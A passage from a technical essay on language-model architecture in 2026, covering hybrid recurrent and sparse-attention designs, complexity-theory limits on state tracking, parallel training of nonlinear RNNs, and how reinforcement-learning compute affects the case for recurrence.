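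Engineers solved much of this problem for Kimi K3. vLLM, another serving program, used to save states in blocks of several thousand tokens, so even when two requests shared almost an entire prompt, there could be no saved state to reuse (vLLM, 2026). The new version can save a state partway through a block, and it gives each request that reuses the state a private copy to overwrite.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) shows how much prefix caching is worth. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million input tokens when it can reuse stored computation and $3.00 when it can't. More than 90% of the input in coding is reusable. At 90%, the average price is $0.57, less than a fifth of the full price. A hybrid model without prefix caching could easily lose more money on repeated prompts than it saved on generation.

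### Sparse attention, the rival remedy

Sparse attention keeps every token's keys and values but reads only some of them. In the version from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a small component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens for each query, and the layer applies ordinary attention to the highest-scoring ones. If it selects 2,048 tokens from a million, attention reads about 0.2% of the cached positions. Unlike a linear recurrence, the layer discards nothing, so the next query can select different tokens.

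A developer can also add sparse attention to a finished transformer. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes this process for a model with 744 billion weights. The team first trained the indexer for 1,000 steps, then trained the model with sparse attention on only 20 billion of the 28.5 trillion tokens it used in all. This reduced attention's computation on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

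The team also tested more efficient layers in a smaller model, GLM-9B, by replacing half of its attention layers and continuing training on 190 billion tokens. The table shows scores on texts of 128,000 tokens for a set of retrieval tasks (RULER) and questions about code (RepoQA).

| Replacement for half of the attention layers | RULER | RepoQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | 65.8 |
| Sliding windows in alternate layers | 44.9 | 39.3 |
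| Sliding windows in layers chosen by a search | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 64.0 | 56.2 |
| Simplified Gated DeltaNet that reuses more of the old weights | 67.0 | 58.5 |

All the replacements reduced accuracy. Sparse attention in a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, lost only 0.35 points on RULER at the same length. *GLM-5* calls sparse attention "lossless by construction", which is an overstatement because an indexer can miss a token that matters. In the full-size model, sparse attention raised the score on one set of questions from 79.7 to 86.0 but lowered the HotpotQA score from 66.3 to 63.0. HotpotQA requires multi-hop reasoning, on which MiniMax's hybrids had done poorly. The comparison also puts recurrence at a disadvantage, because Gated DeltaNet replaced attention in a model that was already trained, while Kimi Linear had its recurrent layers from the start.

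Sparse attention reduces reading and arithmetic but not the memory each user needs, because the server still has to store the whole cache. The indexer also has to look through all earlier tokens, which takes a lot of computation at a million tokens. In GLM-5.2, four consecutive sparse layers share one indexer. According to the project page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, this alone cut the operations per token at that length by a factor of 2.9.

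MiniMax chose sparse attention when it moved away from full attention again in 2026. Its M3 model has 57 sparse-attention layers and three full-attention layers. According to company figures quoted in *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026), M3's method processes the prompt 9.7 times as fast and generates text 15.6 times as fast at a million tokens.

### The leading open models of late 2026

Tan and colleagues compared the designs of 11 leading open models in September 2026. Five had linear-recurrent layers. Five others, including models from DeepSeek and MiniMax, limited or compressed attention without using recurrence. Only one, K2-Horizon, used full attention in every layer. All 11 kept some form of attention that can look up individual tokens. The comparison leaves out closed models such as Claude and GPT, whose developers don't publish these details.

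Recurrence and sparse attention turned out to work well together. The table lists the five recurrent hybrids and a later version of Kimi K3.

| Model | Release (2026) | Recurrent layers | Other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July | 69, Kimi Delta Attention | 24, full attention |
| Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.8-2.4T | August | Three in four, Gated DeltaNet | One in four, full attention |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August | Three in four, Gated DeltaNet | One in four, sparse attention |
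| GLM-5.3-Flash | August | 34, Kimi Delta Attention | 11, sparse attention |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | 69, Kimi Delta Attention | 24, sparse attention |

Zhipu had found recurrent layers inferior in its own tests earlier that year, but for GLM-5.3-Flash it built them into the design before pretraining. The model's documentation, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, reports about 3 times less attention computation and 4.4 times less cache than the purely sparse GLM-5.3, after adjusting for model size. Zhipu serves the model on Chinese chips, whose main constraints are memory capacity and bandwidth. The model's cache per layer is still slightly larger than that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which compresses attention instead of using recurrence.

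According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot kept all 69 recurrent layers in Kimi K3.1 Pro and made the 24 attention layers sparse, so each query attends to at most 2,048 positions.

Once the attention layers take little time, the recurrent states become the bottleneck. A server has to read and update a separate state for every user at every token, so batching doesn't help either. *SketchSSM* (2026) found that the recurrent layers took 42–75% of the time per token in Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash, each running the largest batch it could handle.

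Serving cost explains the return of linear recurrence better than quality does. Sun wrote that "the race for efficient attention is a race to save compute", and both Moonshot and Zhipu present their recurrent layers mainly as a way to serve long texts cheaply. Kimi Linear outperformed an attention-only version of the same model, which suggests that quality may have improved too. But MiniMax's hybrids also looked good at first, and nobody has published an attention-only K3 for comparison. K3 does resolve the main doubt that M2 raised, since it shows that a hybrid with 2.8 trillion weights can compete near the frontier.

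An LSTM also uses little memory during generation, so that advantage doesn't explain why developers chose linear recurrences. An LSTM layer of width 4,096 carries 8,192 numbers, or 16 kilobytes, from one token to the next, far less than any of these matrix states. Such a small state would hold little information about a long text, but the attention layers could make up for some of that. Developers brought back recurrence only in forms where it saves memory during generation and still allows parallel training, which include Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention but not the LSTM.

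## 2022 to 2026: What parallel training cannot compute, and ways to train nonlinear recurrence anyway

The recurrent layers in today's hybrids can be trained in parallel because their state, unlike an LSTM's, does not depend nonlinearly on the previous state. Complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are to compute, describes fairly precisely what layers lose the ability to compute without that nonlinear dependence.

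### Circuits of fixed depth

A logic circuit consists of gates that each take some bits and output a single bit. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so depth measures serial steps. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with the same fixed depth for every input length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of that length. Adding up a long list of numbers is one such problem.

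*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. Attention mostly takes weighted sums over positions, and a threshold circuit can compute such a sum in a fixed number of steps, however many positions there are. A circuit of fixed depth can therefore compute everything that a fixed number of layers does. The proof assumes that for a text of $n$ tokens, each number in the model has on the order of $\log n$ bits, enough to identify any position. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any practical model uses.

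Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any design as parallelizable as the transformer will have similar limits, an idea called the parallelism tradeoff. They also suggested that these limits might help learning by narrowing the range of possible solutions, though they had no evidence for this.

### Five cups

Five cups stand in a row, and a text lists swaps by position: first and third, then third and fifth, then fourth and second. The cup that started in fifth place ends up in third. A single-layer RNN can follow such a list because five cups have only 120 possible arrangements. Its state records the current arrangement and is updated after each swap.

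A model with 24 layers can't go through 1,000 swaps one by one, so it needs a shortcut. Some tracking problems have one. For example, the final position of a light switch depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, and a model can count all the flips at once. With cups, the order of the swaps matters. Shortcuts that use a fixed number of layers still exist for up to four cups, but nobody knows of one for five.

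Composing permutations of five objects is among the hardest problems in the class NC¹. Circuits for this class use gates with a limited number of inputs, and their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses permutations as its test case because other finite-state tracking problems can be converted into this one. If a fixed-depth transformer could solve it at every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most specialists believe they differ, but *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (January 2026) still lists the question as open. It may be settled soon. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes AI-generated proofs from November of other complexity theory results that had seemed out of reach, including VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP.

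### A recurrent state that can't track

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that Mamba and the older S4 are also confined to TC⁰, even though they are recurrent. S4 applies the same transition at every step, and a fixed-depth circuit can compute powers of a fixed matrix. Mamba's transitions vary with the input but are diagonal, so combining them only requires multiplying ordinary numbers, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

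They also trained models on three tracking problems with 60 states each. For each sequence length, they looked for the fewest layers that reached 90% accuracy. One RNN layer was enough for all three problems at every length tested. On the two problems where order matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer, and the transformer often needed the most. One of those two problems lies within TC⁰, so the theory doesn't rule out a fixed-depth solution. Either these designs can't express one or training doesn't find it.

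A one-layer linear recurrence with unrestricted, input-dependent transition matrices learned all three problems. But merging full matrices takes a lot of computation, so Martin and Cundy had used diagonal ones.

### Swapping by reflection

DeltaNet's transition matrix, $R_t = I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top$, is a less compute-intensive way to get beyond diagonal matrices. For a key of length 1, it multiplies the part of the state that lies along $k_t$ by $1 - \beta_t$ and leaves the rest alone. With $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, that part can only shrink or disappear. If $\beta_t$ can go up to 2, the factor can be as low as −1, which reflects the state by reversing the sign of that part. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) showed that, at fixed precision, DeltaNet needs this wider range even to track a light switch. With the wider range, it can represent the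 switch as a number that changes sign at every flip.

A reflection can also swap two cups. With $\beta_t = 2$ and $k_t = (1, 0, -1, 0, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the transition exchanges the first and third elements of the state and changes nothing else. A token that describes an arbitrary rearrangement of five cups may require up to four swaps. *DeltaProduct* (2025) allows for this by applying several such updates per token. Each extra update adds computation but brings the transition closer to an unrestricted matrix.

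These designs are still linear, so they can be trained in parallel. In their 2026 comparison of linear and nonlinear RNNs, Merrill and colleagues proved that four layers of DeltaNet or RWKV-7 can multiply any sequence of 3 × 3 matrices, a problem at least as hard as tracking five cups. A model can therefore track cups without a nonlinear recurrence.

Following pointers appears to be harder. Suppose a text lists links between numbered points, in order of their starting points, with at most one link leaving each point. The task is to decide whether a path leads from point A to point B. An RNN stores its current point and, whenever a link starts there, updates it to the link's endpoint. This requires comparing the input with the state, which a linear update can't do directly. If certain unproven assumptions hold, no linear recurrence of fixed size can solve the problem at every length. Merrill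 and colleagues trained several designs on up to 100 points. All did well at those sizes, but only the nonlinear RNN stayed nearly perfect at up to 300.

### Buying depth with layers or text

A transformer can also overcome the limit if its depth grows with the text. It can combine neighbouring swaps much as a parallel scan does, so 1,000 swaps need about ten rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can do this by running the same block of layers a number of times proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the text. Making the model wider instead would require the width to grow faster than any power of $n$.

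The same proof shows that an ordinary transformer with 32 layers can track any process with a fixed number of states over 107 inputs, and that one with 80 layers can do so over about 440,000. That is about four extra layers for every doubling of the length. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments, the depth that models needed in training also grew with the logarithm of the length.

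The other way to get more depth is to have the model write out its reasoning. If it writes down the arrangement after every swap, each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap. This method works for lists of any length, but it takes many more serial steps than the ten rounds above. Merrill and Sabharwal proved, under the usual assumptions, that the number of written steps must grow faster than $\log n$.

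Recurrent layers can shorten the text a model has to write. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes tasks that a hybrid can solve and a pure transformer can't when each may write a number of tokens proportional to $\log n$. Unlike most results in this area, its limit on transformers doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture, but it does assume that the model's numerical precision stays fixed as the text grows.

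### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues define serial problems more strictly. They count a problem as parallel if circuits can solve it at a depth that grows no faster than some power of $\log n$, so tracking five cups is parallel. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress on problems such as reasoning and decision making requires more serial computation. It concerns much longer chains of steps.

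Liu and colleagues' clearest example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules determine each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The system can carry out any computation, so a general method for jumping ahead to row $N$, the state after $N$ steps, would let every problem that a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps be solved quickly in parallel. Most specialists think that is impossible. They extend the argument to colliding particles, then to video. A model that tracks every object can compute the next frame with little computation. If it loses track of an object behind a wall, it has to simulate the collisions since the object was last visible.

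The evidence is weaker for mathematical question answering, which they include as a hypothesis. Their results also concern the worst case. Most instances in practice may have shortcuts, and an approximate answer may be good enough.

Liu and colleagues list RNNs, repeated layers and chain of thought as methods that can solve serial problems. For RNNs, this depends on the precision of the state. Merrill and colleagues showed in 2026 that circuits of depth $\log^2 n$ can do everything that an RNN with a fixed size and about $\log n$ bits per number can do, which makes such an RNN parallel by Liu and colleagues' definition. A fixed-size state can't hold a row of cells that gets wider as the problem grows. Chain of thought avoids this problem because the written text serves as memory and grows with every step.

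### How much this matters in practice

These theorems may not matter in practice. They apply to sufficiently long inputs, and few documents contain 440,000 consecutive updates to the same objects. Small changes in format can also make a problem easier. Tracking chess pieces is among the hardest problems in NC¹ when each move gives only the starting and target squares, but it may be easier in standard notation, which also names the piece. And a model that can reason in writing isn't limited to TC⁰.

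Supporters of recurrence can reply that trained models reach their limits much sooner than the theorems require, as the experiments with 60 states showed. The 440,000 figure also assumes that all 80 layers are used for tracking, when a real model needs some of them to understand the text. Tracking also matters in video, where there are no written notes on where each object went. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that following identical objects through a video contains the five-cup problem.

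Extra expressive power does not necessarily improve a general language model, but *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) argues from theory that it improves scaling. The paper presents a hybrid model with 7 billion weights that replaces most attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a linear recurrence, so it supports the case for better linear recurrences. Researchers needed a faster way to train nonlinear recurrences before they could test them at a similar size.

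### Guessing every state at once

An RNN's forward pass computes $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ one position at a time. It can instead treat these $T$ equations as one large system and solve them all together with Newton's method. The solver starts with a guess for every state. Near each guess, it replaces $f$ with a straight-line approximation, which gives

$$h_t^{\text{new}} = f(h_{t-1}^{\text{old}}, x_t) + J_t\,(h_{t-1}^{\text{new}} - h_{t-1}^{\text{old}})$$

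where $J_t$, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ with respect to the previous state, calculated at the old guess. The new states depend linearly on one another, so a parallel scan can compute them all. The solver then uses them as its next guess and repeats the process.

This example applies the method to the recurrence $h_t = h_{t-1}^2/10 + x_t$, with $h_0 = 0$ and inputs 2, 1, 3 and 1. The first guess sets every previous state to zero.

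| Position | First guess | After one round | After two rounds | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.18 | 3.196 | 3.196 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.008 | 2.0214 | 2.0214 |

Each round makes at least one more state exactly right, because the first state depends only on the known $h_0$, the second only on the first, and so on. The method therefore always finishes within $T$ rounds. Running all $T$ rounds would take longer than running the RNN in order, so the method saves time only if a few rounds are enough.

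*Parallelizing non-linear sequential models over the sequence length* (2023) introduced this method for RNNs under the name DEER. On a V100, it cut the time for a gated network with a single state element and sequences of a million steps from 8.7 seconds to 15 milliseconds, which is more than 500 times faster. The gain was largest for long sequences and small states.

DEER would be impractical for the LSTM of width 4,096 from the earlier examples. The cell and hidden state together have 8,192 elements, so each Jacobian has 8,192 rows and columns and takes up 134 megabytes. The Jacobians for a text of 1,000 tokens would take up 134 gigabytes, more than an H100 can hold. Merging two steps means multiplying two of these matrices, which takes about 1.1 milliseconds, so a single round would take at least 1.1 seconds. By contrast, running the recurrent half of the layer one token at a time takes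 about 40 milliseconds.

*Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs* (2024) offers two remedies. Quasi-DEER keeps only the diagonal of each Jacobian, so each round takes much less computation but the approximation is cruder. ELK limits how far the states can move in one round, which keeps bad guesses from diverging.

### Predictable networks

The number of rounds depends on whether the network makes small errors grow or shrink. If an error grows by 10% per step, an error of one millionth in the first state reaches 1 after about 145 steps. A set of guesses can then satisfy almost every equation and still be far from the true states. If errors shrink, guesses that nearly satisfy the equations must be close to the true states.

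*Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) made this precise with the largest Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, the average rate at which small disturbances grow. Over $t$ steps, a disturbance changes by a factor of roughly $e^{\lambda t}$. When $\lambda$ is negative, the network is predictable, and the parallel method needs time on the order of $(\log T)^2$ at worst. When $\lambda$ is positive, the problem gets exponentially harder with sequence length, and the method becomes too slow to be useful. Merrill and colleagues point out that $(\log T)^2$ matches the depth they expect for nonlinear RNNs from their own theory.

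A predictable network has vanishing gradients, because the same products of Jacobians determine both how an error grows and how much of the training signal reaches an early state. A slightly negative exponent is a workable compromise. At $\lambda = -0.001$, about 37% of the signal remains after 1,000 steps.

Some applications can't use a cell that stays predictable, because the system they model is itself chaotic. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) uses DEER to train networks that imitate physical and biological systems. According to the paper, the Jacobian products inevitably diverge when the network has to generate chaotic behaviour. Designers of language models can choose a predictable cell instead.

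### ParaRNN: nonlinear networks with 7 billion weights

Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple did this in *ParaRNN* (2025). They made every recurrent matrix in the LSTM and the simpler GRU diagonal. Each element of the GRU's state then depends only on its own previous value, and each element of the LSTM's cell interacts only with the matching element of the hidden state. The Jacobians therefore need only a few numbers per element, and merging two steps takes little computation. They also limited the size of some recurrent weights, which keeps the values in the Jacobians small. Three Newton rounds were enough at both the start and end of training. The backward pass is already linear, so it needs only one scan.

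The solver ran up to 665 times as fast as a naive program that applies the cell step by step. That is a weak baseline, since the simple recurrent unit of 2017 already ran several times as fast as cuDNN's LSTM without a parallel solver. Mamba is a more informative baseline. On sequences of 512 tokens, the modified GRU, called ParaGRU, ran its forward pass about 2.6 times as fast as a stripped-down Mamba layer, and ParaLSTM ran 1.5 times as fast. At 7 billion weights, a training step took 18% longer with ParaGRU than with a transformer, and 38% longer with ParaLSTM.

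Danieli and colleagues trained each design at four sizes, using up to 138 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better.

| Approximate weights | Transformer | Mamba-2 | ParaGRU | ParaLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 17.00 | 16.49 | 18.56 | 18.40 |
| 1 billion | 12.90 | 12.26 | 13.20 | 13.11 |
| 2.9 billion | 10.97 | 10.13 | 10.92 | 10.87 |
| 7 billion | 9.55 | 8.62 | 9.19 | 9.16 |

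The nonlinear networks do worse than the transformer at small sizes but overtake it as they grow. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, the largest ParaGRU scored 65.9%, the transformer 63.0% and ParaLSTM 62.5%. The comparison somewhat favors the RNNs, because their layers include a short convolution and other parts from Mamba that the transformer lacks. Sequences of 2,048 tokens are also too short to reveal the limits of a small state that appear in long documents.

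Mamba-2 had the lowest perplexity at every size and scored 69.8% on HellaSwag, although its recurrence is linear. Nonlinearity did help on artificial tasks. With one layer, both new cells tracked the state of a light switch perfectly, while Mamba-2 and the transformer did little better than chance. But that problem lies within TC⁰, and a linear layer with reflections can solve it. ParaRNN therefore shows that large nonlinear RNNs can train at nearly the speed of a transformer, but not that their nonlinearity makes them better language models.

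The diagonal cells also lack the original LSTM's full recurrent matrices, which made it slow but gave it much of its expressiveness. Without them, elements of the state cannot affect each other within a layer, so any mixing has to wait for the next layer.

### Larger states and training without a backward pass

ParaGRU may have lost to Mamba-2 because its state is small. At 7 billion weights, ParaGRU carries 4,096 numbers per layer, while Mamba-2 carries a matrix for every head. In *M²RNN*, Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that state size limits how well nonlinear RNNs model language, and gave their network a matrix state too. The matrix state also lets tensor cores run the recurrence efficiently, which addresses the problem of idle arithmetic units without a Newton solver.

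The M²RNN results are the best evidence so far that nonlinear recurrence helps with ordinary text. In hybrids with 7 billion weights, M²RNN layers lowered perplexity by 0.4 to 0.5 compared with Gated DeltaNet layers, even though their recurrent states were a third the size. They also tracked state perfectly on sequences longer than any in training. Adding one M²RNN layer to a Gated DeltaNet hybrid raised scores on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, by up to 8 points. A developer might therefore need only a few nonlinear layers, which would limit the computation they require.

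Evolution strategies avoid backpropagation through time. The method makes many copies of a network and adds a different small random change to the weights of each. It runs every copy forward, scores the predictions, and moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well. It doesn't need derivatives or saved states for a backward pass, so it can be used with any recurrent cell. The copies can run in parallel on separate chips.

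The forward pass still has to go through the text in order. In the earlier estimate of a 7.6-day minimum for a million updates, dropping the backward pass would save about half the time if the number of updates stayed the same, but a large model would probably need more updates. Each copy returns a single score, while backpropagation gives a derivative for every weight, so evolution strategies need a huge number of copies to estimate a good update. Copies with different weights also can't share one read of the recurrent matrix, unless the random changes are simple enough for the chip to apply them separately.

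## 2024 to 2026: Reinforcement learning and long reasoning change the compute mix

A transformer can train in parallel only on text that already exists. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own training text, one token at a time. RL took up very little of a language model's training until 2024, when OpenAI's o1 showed that large amounts of RL could teach a model to reason in long chains of thought. As developers spend more compute on generating text, an RNN's sequential processing becomes less of a disadvantage.

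### One step of reinforcement learning

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) divides an RL step into four phases. The model generates several rollouts for each problem in a batch. A program or another model scores them, for example by checking the final answer or running tests on code. The training software then updates the weights to make the better rollouts more likely and copies the new weights to the chips that generate the next batch.

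A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares rollouts for the same problem. If rollout $j$ gets the reward $R_j$, its advantage is

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and one rollout out of four is correct. The correct rollout then has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58, so the update makes the tokens of the correct rollout more likely and those of the others less likely. If all four rollouts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them, even though they took just as long to generate.

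The rollouts are complete before the update begins, so a transformer can compute the probabilities of all their tokens in one parallel pass. The 24-layer transformer from the earlier examples needs 240,000 serial steps to generate a rollout of 10,000 tokens, but only 48 to train on it (24 forward and 24 backward).

If the model uses tools, it also has to wait for their results, and a recurrent network would have to wait just as long. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) measured this delay for coding agents that took 150 actions each. Starting the software environment and running the actions took 23 to 43 seconds per rollout, not counting the model's own time.

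### Where the time goes

Generation takes most of the time in an RL step but only about a quarter of the arithmetic. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts about two operations per weight to generate a token and six to train on it. In tests by Gholipour and colleagues, generation took 49% of the step time on ordinary requests and 58% on requests with longer chains of thought. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 81% for an 8-billion-weight model and 87% for a 30-billion-weight model. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026), generation took 65–72% of the step time, and in one setting it took 134 seconds per step while the update took 31.

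Generation is slow partly because the chip has to read the weights again for every token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that a model with 70 billion weights would use 0.6% of the peak arithmetic throughput of A100 chips when generating a single rollout. Generating 64 rollouts together raises the arithmetic intensity (operations per byte read from memory) from 1 to 64, which is still below the 156 needed to reach that peak.

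The other main cause is that some rollouts are much longer than the rest. *EfficientRollout* (2026) measured one step in which half the rollouts finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took 123 seconds. For three-quarters of that time, the chips were working on less than 1% of the rollouts.

Longer reasoning makes both problems worse. Rollouts for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 reasoning models averaged over 10,000 tokens, with a maximum of 32,768. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, rollouts for the company's coding models can span hundreds of thousands of tokens.

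### GLM-5's asynchronous design

Many developers now run generation and training at the same time, so training doesn't wait for the slowest rollout. *GLM-5* describes such a system for training agents. One group of GPUs generates rollouts continuously while another updates the weights. Once enough rollouts have finished, the system sends them to the training GPUs as a batch. After a set number of updates, it copies the new weights to the generating GPUs. More than 1,000 rollouts can be in progress at once.

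A long rollout may therefore start with one version of the weights and end with another. The system records the probability of each token when the model generates it, and later compares it with the token's probability under the current weights:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(\text{token } t)}{\pi_{\text{rollout}}(\text{token } t)}$$

If this ratio is too far from 1, the update excludes the token. The system also discards a rollout if the oldest weights used to generate it are too many versions behind, or if its software environment crashed.

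Meituan's *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) reports that an asynchronous design made training more than three times as fast. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar system that can replace the weights during a rollout, so later tokens come from a newer model.

Asynchronous training creates a problem for nonlinear recurrence. In principle, an RNN could save its hidden states during generation and use them for the backward pass. But if the weights have changed since then, the saved states are out of date, and the network has to reprocess the whole rollout token by token before it can compute the gradients. A transformer can reprocess the rollout in one parallel pass.

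### How much of training is reinforcement learning?

Some of the highest reported shares come from Cursor, which builds on other companies' pretrained models. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5 went into Cursor's own training and 15% into the two Kimi models it builds on. The 85% includes continued pretraining as well as RL. The digital agency Digital Applied reports that post-training for an earlier version, Composer 1.5, used more compute than pretraining its base model. For *CantoneseLLM v2*, which also started from existing models, RL took 1,697 GPU-hours, and the team's other training stages took a total of 327.

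The share is much lower for Olmo 3, whose developers did their own pretraining. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the compute and energy used at each stage. For the reasoning model with 32 billion weights, training the base model took 1.12 million GPU-hours. The preference optimisation and RL that followed took about 97,000, or 8% of the total. Generating rollouts used 87% of the energy in those later stages, which works out to about 5% of the energy for the whole run.

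These figures cover only final training runs, and developers experiment more with RL than with pretraining. Experiments and failed runs made up 68.5% of the compute for Olmo 3's pretraining, but over 91% for each stage of post-training. Counting them raises post-training's share of Olmo 3's total compute from about 8% to at least 16%.

RL's share of training compute was far smaller in 2024, when the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* listed 5,000 GPU-hours for all post-training out of 2.79 million, or about 0.2%. By September 2025, *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* reported an RL budget of nearly 20% of pretraining compute.

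Information about the largest laboratories is less precise. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in June 2025 that these laboratories generally spent little on RL compared with pretraining. By the following January, Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the same firm, described the laboratories as "laser focused" on scaling RL compute.

Epoch AI studied OpenAI, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) and found that final training runs are also only a small part of what AI companies spend on research and development compute. Morrison and colleagues cite a range of 10–23% for three major companies. They also cite evidence that serving a model at scale can cost as much as training it, or more. Serving consists largely of generation, so a developer choosing a design should consider serving costs too.

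### The argument for recurrence and the reply

An RNN and a transformer with 24 layers each need 240,000 serial steps to generate a rollout of 10,000 tokens. The update then adds about 20,000 steps for the RNN and 48 for the transformer. Over the whole RL step, the RNN's serial chain is only 8% longer, whereas in pretraining on a text of the same length it would be over 400 times as long. Some forecasts that developers will adopt full recurrence are based on this argument.

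RL also provides the large batches that an RNN needs. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) gives about 8,000 rollouts per step as typical for a model with 32 billion weights. The 4,096-wide LSTM layer from the earlier examples needs about 295 sequences to keep an H100 busy, so 8,000 rollouts could occupy about 27 chips per layer, compared with seven in the pretraining example. But memory is an obstacle. If each rollout is 10,000 tokens long, the saved values for 295 rollouts would fill 145 gigabytes per layer, nearly twice what an H100 can hold.

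The argument is weaker if the top layer's output at each token feeds into the bottom layer at the next. The update would then need 240,000 steps forward and 240,000 back, so the RL step's serial chain would be three times as long as a transformer's.

The main counterargument is that RL still involves a lot of parallel work. Each rollout is sequential, but thousands can run at once on the same chips, and better batching and scheduling reduce the share of time spent on generation. Agents also read long files and tool outputs, which a transformer can process in parallel.

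A transformer can also speed up generation by checking drafted tokens in parallel, as in speculative decoding. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* reports that this cut generation from 134 to 87 seconds per step in one setting and from 100 to 57 in another. A model with feedback from its top layer to its bottom layer would lose this speedup because it couldn't check the drafted tokens in parallel.

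RL also depends on a good base model. For the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor gave a smaller model three different amounts of continued pretraining, then ran identical RL on each version. The versions that predicted code better before RL also earned higher rewards after it. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that pretraining should get the largest share of a developer's total training budget. In this analytical model, the best share for RL rises with the budget at first, then falls. Real training is more complicated, but the result shows RL's share won't necessarily keep growing. Even Cursor is now training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

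### A break-even calculation

Let $r$ be the share of a transformer's training cost that goes to generation. Suppose a recurrent model generates each token at the same cost, but needs $k$ times as much chip time for everything else, including pretraining and RL updates. For the same number of tokens, its cost relative to the transformer is $r + k(1-r)$. It breaks even if it learns enough from each token to need $g$ times fewer tokens, where

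$$g = r + k(1-r)$$

The table gives the required gain $g$. The first column of results uses Olmo 3's 5% share for generation. The 60% column would roughly fit Composer 2.5 if all of Cursor's own training were RL and generation took 70% of it, which is a generous assumption. The 90% column is hypothetical.

| Slowdown on everything else ($k$) | $r$ = 5% | $r$ = 60% | $r$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.18 (ParaGRU) | 1.17 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
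| 1.85 (RNMT+) | 1.81 | 1.34 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 9.55 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 95 | 41 | 10.9 |

RL greatly reduces the gain in learning per token that a moderately slower model needs. At RNMT+'s slowdown of 1.85, the required gain falls from 81% to 34% as generation's share of compute, $r$, rises from 5% to 60%. But at the 60% share, a model that is ten times slower would still have to learn 4.6 times as much per token. Counting the compute used for serving also helps the recurrent model. If serving used as much compute as training and consisted entirely of generation, $r$ for Olmo 3 would rise from 5% to about 53%.

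The required gain never falls below 1 under these assumptions, so a recurrent model has to learn at least as efficiently as a transformer. The LSTM learned much less efficiently in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, and more RL wouldn't make up the difference.

A recurrent model might save tokens only in its rollouts, for example because it can reason in hidden states and write less. Its relative cost would then be $r/g + k(1-r)$. However large $g$ is, the model can break even only if $r$ is greater than $1 - 1/k$, so generation must account for more than 46% of the transformer's cost if the slowdown is 1.85, and more than 90% if it is 10.

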